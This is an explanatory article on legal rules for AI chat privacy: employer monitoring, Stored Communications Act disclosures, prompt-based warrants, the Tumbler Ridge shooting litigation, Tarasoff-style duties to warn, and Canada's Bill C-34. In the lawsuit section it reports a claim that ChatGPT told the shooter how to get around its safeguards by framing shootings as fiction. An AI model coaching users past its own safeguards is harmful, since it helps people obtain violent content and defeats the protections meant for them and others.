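An employer could search three months of Copilot prompts as easily as British Telecom searched Microsoft Teams messages at its contact centre in Dundee. After a single report of misuse, the company went through three months of messages between colleagues and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won their unfair dismissal claims, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553, and the judge found that the managers had approached the matter with "a completely closed mind".

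All these employers lost, but their cases are weak evidence of how such dismissals usually end, because many people accept a settlement or never learn what prompted the decision. Most US workers can also lose their jobs without a stated reason, so a similar American case might never reach a judge.

### Employers' reasons and workers' objections

Preventing leaks is the reason that fits AI chats best. An employee who pastes a client's file into an outside chatbot has sent it to another company, even if nobody there reads it. The Beijing insurer's worry was reasonable, but the insurer had failed to give its staff a rule.

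Some employers are also legally required to keep records. OpenAI launched its compliance interface with finance, healthcare, legal and government customers in mind, because they have logging and audit duties. Several tools in Anthropic's list archive chats to meet US securities rules. A broker's employer may have to keep business messages even if it doesn't want to read them.

Harassment is a harder case. An employer could hardly ignore a Dutch employee who made and spread pornographic deepfakes of people including female colleagues. Rotterdam.nieuws.nl's *Werknemer verliest baan na pornografische deepfakes* (2026) reports that the court nevertheless rejected his instant dismissal, because the employer couldn't adequately prove that he had made new images after an earlier offence. The court did agree that his contract should end. Most AI chats don't resemble this case. The claims handler's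 outburst reached only software, but tools designed for messages between people treat it in much the same way as a threat sent to a colleague on Teams.

Workers object most to how personal the material is. Illingworth's examples are health questions, applications for other jobs and grievances about a manager. Some of these subjects involve a dispute with the employer itself. The company read the Dutch consultant's plans for bargaining with it, and the court's award couldn't undo that.

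Monitoring can also be hard on employees who have done nothing wrong. In a New Jersey lawsuit, a remote worker alleges that her company dismissed her after she objected to AI software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day. Her doctor had cited anxiety and flare-ups of lupus, according to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026). Her claims are unproven and concern cameras, but an employee who knows that compliance staff can search her prompts may stop asking about her health.

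Employers' reasons justify some of these tools much better than others. A company can stop a leak by blocking a client's account number as someone pastes it, without keeping the rest of the conversation. A securities firm may have to archive its brokers' chats, but that duty doesn't require it to scan them for bad language or to tell a manager that an employee is angry with him.

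## When the law permits or requires disclosure to police

An employer that owns the workspace can read its staff's chats almost at will, but a provider needs a legal basis to give a user's chats to the police, at least if the Stored Communications Act applies to it. Congress wrote this 1986 law, the main US privacy law for stored messages, with early email and data-processing services in mind. Section 2702 of Title 18 of the US Code governs what a provider may disclose voluntarily, and section 2703 governs what the police can compel it to disclose.

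### What a provider may volunteer

Section 2702, as FindLaw reproduces it, begins with a general ban: a company that offers a communication service to the public may not "knowingly divulge" the contents of a stored message to anyone. A similar ban applies to companies that store or process data for the public. The provider also may not volunteer names, addresses and other account records to a government body, but the Act lets it give them to anybody else.

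A list of exceptions follows, and the one that best fits a proactive referral over violence is the emergency exception in § 2702(b)(8). Its conditions are:

- the recipient is a government body
- the provider believes, in good faith, that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person
- the provider believes that the emergency requires disclosure without delay
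- the communications it discloses relate to the emergency

A matching exception covers account records, so the provider can send the user's name and address along with the message.

These conditions are looser than OpenAI's published standard. The person in danger can be the user, so the Act would let a provider report a suicidal user to the police, which OpenAI has said it doesn't do. A provider can also report lawfully if it sincerely but mistakenly believes there is an emergency. If the warehouse worker had followed his angry message by asking for his supervisor's home address and how to load a pistol, the provider could probably report him lawfully even if he turned out to be writing a short story. It would have a harder time justifying disclosing his messages about his debts, which are unrelated to the emergency.

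Because disclosure is voluntary, a provider that does not disclose a threat does not violate the Act, even if someone dies. This is one reason some scholars have proposed a separate duty to report.

Congress provided for some oversight by requiring the Attorney General to tell two of its committees each year the number of accounts whose contents the Justice Department received through emergency disclosures. The report must also summarise why providers made the disclosures in cases that the department closed without charges. It could give a rough idea of how often these disclosures lead to no charges, but it leaves out referrals to city police and county sheriffs, including the one in Florida.

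Some of the other exceptions fit chatbots badly. A provider may give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to relate to a crime, even without an emergency. A confession that someone comes across while rating answers might count as obtained inadvertently, but it is hard to say that of a message flagged by a classifier that was looking for threats. Providers may also disclose contents to protect their own rights or property, for example when a user is attacking their systems.

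Consent is another exception. Either the sender or the "intended recipient" can consent to disclosure. The recipient of an email is usually another person, but a chatbot company could argue that it is the recipient of every prompt and can therefore consent to its own disclosures. If that argument succeeded, very little of the ban would remain.

### What the police can demand

Section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets stricter requirements for police when they seek more revealing data.

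| What the police want | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Name, address, session times, network address and payment details | A subpoena |
| Other account records | A court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation |
| Contents that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less | A warrant |
| Older contents, or contents held by a remote computing service | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer |

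To issue a warrant, a judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The 180-day line dates from a time when people downloaded their email and, according to a Lawfare article, providers soon deleted whatever was left on the server. In 2010, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that people reasonably expect privacy in emails that a provider stores. The court found the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it lets the government obtain the contents of those emails without a warrant.

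That ruling binds only the courts of one federal circuit, but large technology companies now generally require a warrant before disclosing contents anywhere in the US. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) also requires one. The policy of Elon Musk's company xAI is vaguer and mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant", according to *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, a lecture by the surveillance law specialist Pfefferkorn (2026).

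Police can require a provider to preserve the data it holds for 90 days without first getting a judge's approval, and they can renew the request once for another 90 days. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that such requests quietly override the delete button and temporary chats.

Officers with a warrant don't have to tell the user, but OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to notify users of government demands, except in emergencies or when the law forbids it. A user who knows about a warrant can try to challenge it. One securities-fraud defendant in Manhattan argued that a warrant for his ChatGPT records would expose his defence strategy. In June 2026 the judge let the warrant stand but left him free to claim privilege over particular items later (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*).

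A user who sues the provider afterwards is unlikely to succeed. Section 2703 blocks lawsuits over information a provider supplies under a warrant, a subpoena or "statutory authorization", and the last of these appears to cover emergency disclosures.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Act applies to electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for their customers. It dates from 1986, before chatbots were offered to the public, and lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot counts as either.

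Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies are at least one of the two kinds of service and that both prompts and replies are protected contents. For more than twenty years, courts have treated exchanges of data between visitors and websites as electronic communications, even though only a company's computer is at the other end, so conversations with an AI could qualify too. *From Prompt to Production*, an article in Colorado Lawyer, likewise concludes that chat platforms may well be both kinds of service.

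Federal agents seem to agree, since they cited section 2703 when they applied for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025. Pfefferkorn admits that this is weak evidence, because the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants.

Providers' own access to chats raises a more serious doubt about whether the Act protects them. Its ban on disclosure by remote computing services covers contents only if a company holds them "solely" to store or process them for the customer and isn't authorized to access them to provide other services. OpenAI's staff can open consumer chats for several other reasons, including to improve its models. In 2024, a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that the Act didn't protect messages held by Snap and Meta, because the companies could access them for their own business purposes. A man accused of murder had sought the messages from the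 victim's accounts.

The state's Supreme Court took up the case, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists it as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, wants the court to hold that the Act applies even when companies have legitimate reasons to access messages. If the appeals court's reasoning stands, the Act will protect chats least at the companies that use them most. A bank whose contract rules out training and human review would have a better claim to protection than someone using a free account.

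If the Act doesn't apply, neither do its emergency conditions, and a provider could send a worrying chat to the police, or to anyone else, limited only by its own promises and other privacy laws. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act applies and use its emergency exception only as a benchmark for a fair referral.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A requires providers to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. If an offence involving child sexual abuse material seems only planned or imminent, the provider may report it but doesn't have to.

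The provider largely decides what goes into a report, which can include the user's identity, network address and location, the files themselves, and the complete communication. The provider must preserve the reported material for a year. Before 2024, the required period was 90 days.

According to PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, a service with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can currently be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. The section has no penalty for a mistaken report, so a company in doubt has good reason to report.

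This duty may have the same gap as the Stored Communications Act, because the law defines a "provider" as one of the same two kinds of service, but OpenAI reports anyway. Section 2258A also includes a disclaimer that providers don't have to monitor users or scan for this material, which matters a good deal in court.

### When a company's search counts as the state's

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, like the guarantee of due process, binds only the government. The Supreme Court has held since 1921 that private parties don't violate it by searching, even if they give what they find to the police. A company's scan counts as a government search only if the company was acting as the government's agent. To decide that, courts usually ask whether officials knew of and encouraged the search, and whether the company was trying to help the police or had its own reasons.

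Courts applying this test normally treat providers as private actors, because they have business reasons to keep abuse off their services and section 2258A lets them choose whether to scan. That could change if a law required them to scan. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated railway companies' drug tests as government searches, including some that federal rules authorised but did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged them. A law ordering providers to search every chat for threats might therefore make the resulting evidence harder to use.

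Even when a company's search is private, the police need a warrant to look further than the company did. In a 1984 case, staff at a delivery firm opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, and the Supreme Court let federal agents look again at what the staff had already seen. In 2021 a federal appeals court applied the same principle to email. Google's software had matched four attachments to known abuse images, but no employee had opened them, and the court held that an officer needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have allowed officers to view similarly matched files without a warrant.

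Human review can therefore affect whether the police need a warrant. Once a reviewer has read the warehouse worker's messages, the police can probably read them without one. If only a classifier has flagged them, he has a decent argument that the police need a warrant, because inferring what someone meant is far less certain than matching two files. Either way, the police would normally need a warrant for the rest of his account.

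### Warrants that start from a prompt

Most warrants name a suspect or an account. A reverse warrant instead specifies a place, a search term or a prompt, and requires the company to identify who was there or who typed it. This could bring someone to police attention even if no system ever flagged their chats.

The first known warrant to OpenAI based on a user's prompts became public in October 2025. A federal agent was chatting undercover with the administrator of dark-web sites for child abuse material, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his exchanges. heise online's *Precedent* describes two of these exchanges: a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, and a poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump. The agents got a warrant for the account's data, including other conversations and payment data, and OpenAI sent a spreadsheet.

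In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considers this warrant properly drawn. The agents already had evidence against the man, and the replies were so distinctive that they were very unlikely to match anyone else's. By contrast, a warrant for everyone who searched for a street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests and someone delivering pizza.

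OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify accounts "unambiguously", which should rule out a broad prompt warrant. But the company's response suggests that it can search its records for a prompt, and Pfefferkorn expects the police to notice. A geofence warrant covers every phone near a place at a given time. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on geofence warrants in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police looking for a man who robbed a credit union in Virginia had a warrant covering phones within 150 metres of it during an hour around the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. Officers narrowed these to nine, got a longer record of their movements, and then asked for the names of three. One was the man they charged. The other two apparently had nothing to do with the robbery, according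 to another Lawfare article.

By six votes to three, the Court held that the police had conducted a search, because people reasonably expect their phone's location records to stay private. The government made two main arguments, and both failed:

- Two hours of data was too little to count. Justice Elena Kagan replied that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment has never allowed the police a free sample.
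- The user had given up his privacy by letting Google collect the data. The Court had accepted that argument in the 1970s for bank records and dialled phone numbers. It refused to extend it to location records, which it compared to a personal journal and to emails and photographs that people store with Google but regard as their own.

The justices left the lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid, based on whether the police had shown probable cause at each step and described specifically enough what they were looking for. Even when a warrant is invalid, courts often admit the resulting evidence if officers relied on the warrant in good faith, as the trial judge had done in this case.

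*Chatrie* doesn't mention AI, and lawyers disagree about its reach. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it a modest step, while ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) calls it a significant extension of earlier law. Suarez and Mieczkowski think *Chatrie* undercuts the claim that chatbot users have surrendered their privacy, but consider *Warshak* the better authority for protecting what users wrote. Their reading is persuasive, because a chat log seems at least as close to a personal journal as a list of map coordinates is. But a panel in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* suggested that users who connect outside plug-ins might have a weaker claim to privacy, because more companies can see their data.

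Broad prompt warrants are also hard to justify because the police would have no particular reason to suspect most of the people they identify. A warrant for everyone who had asked a chatbot how to dispose of a body, for example, would include many crime writers. One federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are unconstitutional for a similar reason. Colorado's Supreme Court found in 2023 that people have a privacy interest in their search history, but Pennsylvania's disagreed. NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that lawyers should challenge the less protective rulings after *Chatrie* and that prompts deserve the same protection as searches.

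None of this protects a user whose provider contacts the police unprompted, because *Chatrie* limits only what the police can demand.

### Europe, Canada and the UK

Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Hosting services are those that store information at a user's request. The duty applies whether the crime has already happened or is likely to happen, and the threat need not be imminent. Like section 2258A, the EU law doesn't require companies to monitor everything to find such cases.

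It is uncertain whether Article 18 covers private chats with an AI, because the EU wrote the rule mainly for websites and social media. OpenAI's Irish company published its *Transparency Report 2025* under the same law, so it evidently accepts that the law covers at least some of its services. The company requires an order from an Irish judge or a formal request between governments before it gives data to European police. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 2026, is meant to speed up this process by letting authorities in one member state send orders directly to providers in another.

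Canada's federal privacy law for businesses permits disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Unlike the US exception, it requires the company to tell the person the information is about, if they are alive, in writing and without delay. The law would have allowed OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 if the company had judged the danger to be an emergency, but didn't require it to. Canada does require internet services to report child sexual abuse material.

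British data protection law also lets companies share personal data to save a life or prevent a crime. Companies have no general duty to report threats of violence, though withholding information that could help prevent an act of terrorism can be an offence. Since 2022, an agreement with the US has let British authorities send orders directly to American companies in serious cases. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for such orders.

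### How many requests and reports there are

Government requests to OpenAI have grown quickly since late 2024.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

According to OpenAI's figures, requests for user content and requests for other data each grew about elevenfold in eighteen months. The numbers are still small for a service with more than a billion users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the contents of 84 accounts and other data from 307.

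Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same half-year. It provided data for the two content requests and for seven of the 20 non-content requests. It received no emergency requests and seven requests to preserve data, which covered 29 accounts. OpenAI's table for that period has no line for preservation requests.

OpenAI's child-safety reports to NCMEC rose from 75,027 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 in the first half of 2026. These figures don't show how many people it reported, because OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or image and includes follow-up reports on serious cases in the total. The increase could reflect better detection, more users or more abuse.

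National security requests are missing from the main counts because US law allows companies to publish them only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, so the number could be anywhere from zero to more than three times its count of ordinary content requests. The government-request tables also leave out proactive referrals and demands from private litigants, and they don't break down requests by country or suspected crime.

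AI providers' figures also leave out requests that go to someone other than the provider, such as a police request to an insurance company for a claims handler's prompts. Anthropic encourages government agencies to ask its customers for data directly where possible.

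## The case for reporting more dangerous users

US law mostly lets providers decide whether to call the police when a user seems violent. People who want more reporting think companies shouldn't have that choice. Banning dangerous users removes them from one service, but it doesn't warn the people they might hurt, and the company's staff may be the only ones who have seen the signs.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

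In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,700 people in northern British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence. The software flagged her conversations several times that month, according to Owen and Hayes' *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), a memo to Canadian ministers from two McGill University researchers. OpenAI classed the activity as "furtherance of violent activities", the Associated Press reported in *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

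OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules, and staff debated whether to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The company's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it decided that the account did not meet it. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later wrote to the Canadian government that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

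Survivors of the shooting give a different account of that debate. In complaints described in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat "against real people" and recommended calling the RCMP. They say the company's head of global affairs, who oversees public relations, or one of his subordinates overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that this executive was involved and denied that public relations played any part. His statement, as Bond quotes it, leaves open whether the investigators wanted to call the RCMP.

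The teenager opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after it learned of the shooting.

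Federal ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa two weeks later. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said afterwards that there had been "of course a failure", according to Taylor's *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, told reporters that if changes were "not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes", The Logic reported. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026).

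### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued first, in March. Seven families sued in a San Francisco federal court in April, and thirty people who had been at the school, including teachers, students and a principal, followed in September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the September suits because it had walked away from mediation, a decision he called "inexcusable and disgraceful", according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

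The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI knew far more than a search company would. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Claims Journal (2026), "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. In the April suits, they also claim that ChatGPT is a defective product, built to reinforce violent thoughts when it should have challenged them.

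British Columbia's government sued OpenAI on 21 September and alleged in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The province had also asked OpenAI for the shooter's chats, and the company refused.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. It has also asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that no law required it to report the user. It filed that motion weeks before a less redacted version of it became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to act.

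OpenAI failed to keep the chats sealed. On 3 December the judge allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, a point on which lawyers disagree. Her order describes a user who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

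Both sides rely on the conversations. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support OpenAI's claim that the chatbot often behaved as intended. They also suggest she kept asking for things it was trained to refuse, which helps the families' argument that the company had plenty of warning.

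### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter went to Solomon on 26 February, two days after the meeting in Ottawa. OpenAI promised to:

- keep revising its criteria for referring users to the police, with advice from the Canadian government and experts
- set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- point users in distress to help in their own area
- get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess how readily its software flags violence

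OpenAI had already made the most important change, which was to adopt "more flexible" criteria that let it refer someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

OpenAI kept the word "imminent" in its threshold, but the word must now mean something looser. OpenAI had found no imminent planning at the time of the ban, eight months before the attack. If the same chats would now lead to a referral, the company no longer needs signs that an attack is days away. That is roughly what the families wanted, but it also makes the threshold harder for outsiders to predict, since OpenAI hasn't published the detailed criteria.

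O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI had begun to rethink its criteria before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention rechecking accounts the company had already banned. A week later, Solomon asked for something similar. He wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). Publishing the results of such a review would be valuable because it would show how many other people the looser criteria cover.

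### The duty that therapists have

American law doesn't usually hold people responsible for failing to prevent someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from a California murder. In 1969, a psychiatric patient at a University of California hospital told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided he needed to be confined and notified the campus police, who detained him briefly, found him rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

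Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is likely to attack someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty applies only if the potential victim is reasonably identifiable. California later put the duty into a statute, and a therapist can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

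Other states followed to different degrees. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states with a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to warn but don't require it, and four with neither rule. Courts also disagree about how clearly a patient must have identified the victim. Some ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer link between the threat and the person harmed.

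### Extending the duty to AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* could apply to AI companies. That duty depends on special knowledge of a danger and some responsibility for the person who poses it, and courts can adapt both ideas to new relationships. AI companies already have software that flags dangerous conversations and staff who read them. When those staff recognise a serious threat, Lior argues, the law could reasonably require the company to act.

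She also thinks the duty would be easier to justify for an AI company than for a therapist. Therapists have to break a strict promise of confidentiality to warn anyone, while AI companies have promised their users much less. That makes disclosure simpler for the company, but someone who tells a chatbot what they would otherwise tell a therapist loses just as much privacy when the police read it.

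A duty to warn would also simplify the lawsuits. Courts could ask whether the company took reasonable care once it knew of a danger, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a "product" and whether its design is defective.

OpenAI's founder has suggested that chats with an AI might deserve the confidentiality that protects conversations with a therapist. The law professor Ryan Calo replied that even therapists' confidentiality doesn't necessarily hold when someone is about to be harmed, as the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab reported in *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). A company that wanted therapists' confidentiality would have a hard time refusing their duty to protect people at risk. A separate article proposes a *Tarasoff* duty for companies that market AI psychotherapy apps, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have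 a Legal Duty* calls the argument "legally plausible". The case is stronger for those apps than for ChatGPT, because their makers invite people to treat the software as a therapist.

Lior sees serious problems with a broad duty. Trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and she doubts that content reviewers would do better. With so many users, even a small error rate could produce many false alarms. Many violent messages also don't name a victim, so the company may not know whom to warn.

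For these reasons she proposes a narrow version of the duty. In a shorter article, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), she suggests that it should arise only when software has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the flag, and that it should start with the most serious and credible threats. The Tumbler Ridge account would clearly qualify for consideration because it met both conditions.

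The Florida State University shooting is a less clear case. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people there after allegedly asking ChatGPT at length how to use his weapon most effectively. A victim's widow is suing OpenAI, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into the company. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that the constitutional protection of free speech shields it, which the widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Under Lior's narrow rule, she would have to show that OpenAI's software had flagged the gunman and that someone at the company had read his chats.

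The narrow rule could also give companies a reason to look less closely. If reading a flagged chat creates a legal duty, a company can avoid the duty by having software ban users without human review. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance. Courts may do so when a provider turns off its monitoring after a lawsuit, but they would find it harder when a provider has given up access to the text for good privacy reasons, as some now do for business customers.

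### Whether a reviewer is like a therapist

OpenAI told the court that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", and it has a fair point. A therapist is a licensed professional who has agreed to treat a particular person. They can ask a patient whether he owns a gun, watch how he reacts, arrange another appointment or try to have him admitted to hospital. A reviewer at OpenAI reads a stranger's chats afterward and usually can't ask anything, and the user may not know that the reviewer exists.

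OpenAI may have some advantages over therapists in judging which users are dangerous. It now consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, and its staff may be able to read months of conversations, which is more than many therapists hear. Kwon says that the company's investigators work hard to develop standards for reporting. Because OpenAI uses specialists to decide which users are dangerous, it can't easily argue that it is incapable of judging.

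The effect of applying the *Tarasoff* rule to AI companies would depend on which part a court or legislature borrows. Therapists are responsible for dangers they recognise and for dangers they *should* have recognised. The second part would expose a provider to a lawsuit over every attack that followed a dismissed flag. The provider would probably protect itself by reporting almost anything that looked like a threat, including the angry warehouse worker's message. A duty limited to dangers that the company's staff had actually recognised would avoid most of this. The company would not need to be unusually good at predicting danger, but its management could not ignore investigators who concluded that someone was dangerous.

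Under that limited rule, the Tumbler Ridge cases would depend heavily on what OpenAI's investigators concluded in June 2025. The families would have a strong claim if the investigators judged the threat credible and recommended calling the police, but a much weaker one if they were divided or agreed that the danger wasn't imminent.

### What lawmakers have proposed

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants laws that require companies to report violent threats. In NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), he called Tumbler Ridge a clear demonstration of the "moral hazard" of leaving safety decisions to OpenAI. A looser voluntary threshold wouldn't address his objection to OpenAI making these decisions, because the company could tighten its criteria again later without asking anyone.

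In June, Canada's government introduced its main response, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), also called the Safe Social Media Act. The bill covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. If a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The same applies to suicide and self-harm.

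The bill would require social media companies to publish their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police when content suggests that someone may kill or seriously injure another person, and to state how many notifications they made. The part on chatbots has a similarly worded requirement for criteria and processes. The bill doesn't require a company to call the police, and a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

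According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, a new regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, and the federal government could make further rules for users who express violent intentions. British Columbia's attorney general said the bill fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

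| Standard | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy in June 2025 | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | OpenAI notifies the police |
| OpenAI's policy since the change | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user hasn't discussed a target, means or time | OpenAI notifies the police |
| California's rule for therapists | A serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim | The therapist must take reasonable care to protect the victim |
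| Lior's narrow duty | A serious, credible threat that software has flagged and a human has reviewed | The company must warn the authorities or the people at risk |
| Bill C-34 | A stated intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone | The chatbot must stop and direct the user to a crisis service |

Bill C-34 is not yet law. After a debate in October, the House of Commons sent it to its heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill there. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expects changes. These could include a reporting duty. The EU already requires some online services to report suspected threats to life, though it is uncertain whether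 that rule covers private AI chats.

### Whether a call would have prevented the attack

British Columbia claims only that one telephone call "could have" prevented the shooting. Police already had a file on the teenager, who had a history of mental health contacts with them, and a referral would have added to it. Officers who knew her history might have taken a report about gun violence more seriously than OpenAI's reviewers could, and they might have visited the house and asked what weapons were in it. Or they might have treated the report as more of what they had seen before.

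The timing makes it less certain that a report would have prevented the attack. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, and she may not yet have had a plan that police could discover. A single police visit that summer might have led to treatment, or it might have had no effect. OpenAI also seems to have had no direct contact with Canadian police at the time, so a report could have taken longer to reach them.

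In the *Tarasoff* case, the doctors did tell the police, who detained and questioned the man, but he still killed Tarasoff. A referral helps only if the people who receive it can tell that the danger is real and have some lawful way to reduce it. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that what causes someone to commit an atrocity "is often not clear", and he worries that strict rules could make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

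Even so, the ban by itself achieved very little. She came back under another account, and OpenAI says she later grew frustrated with ChatGPT's safer answers and wrote that she would switch to another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. A provider that bans a user, or whose chatbot refuses to help, may lose sight of them. In June 2025 OpenAI had her chats and its people were discussing what to do, and it may not have had as good an opportunity again.

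A call would probably have made it somewhat more likely that she got help and that the town avoided the attack. That is a good reason to have called in this case. It is a weaker reason for a general duty to report, because lawmakers would have to apply the same threshold to everyone whose chats look similar, and most of those people may never hurt anyone.

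## The case for rare referrals under published conditions

People who want referrals to stay rare mainly worry about users who were only angry or writing a story. They accept that a provider should sometimes call the police on its own initiative, but only as a narrow exception, and only if it has told users in advance what would make it do so. Cheon and colleagues set out a detailed version of this view in October 2026, based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

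### Why the setting matters

In Nissenbaum's theory, each setting where people share information has norms about where that information may go next. A patient who tells her doctor about her drinking expects him to tell a liver specialist. If he tells her employer instead, he violates her privacy, even though he tells only one person in either case.

Five elements describe any flow of information: who sends it, who receives it, who it is about, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it is shared, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal requirement. Changing any of them creates a different flow, which needs its own justification.

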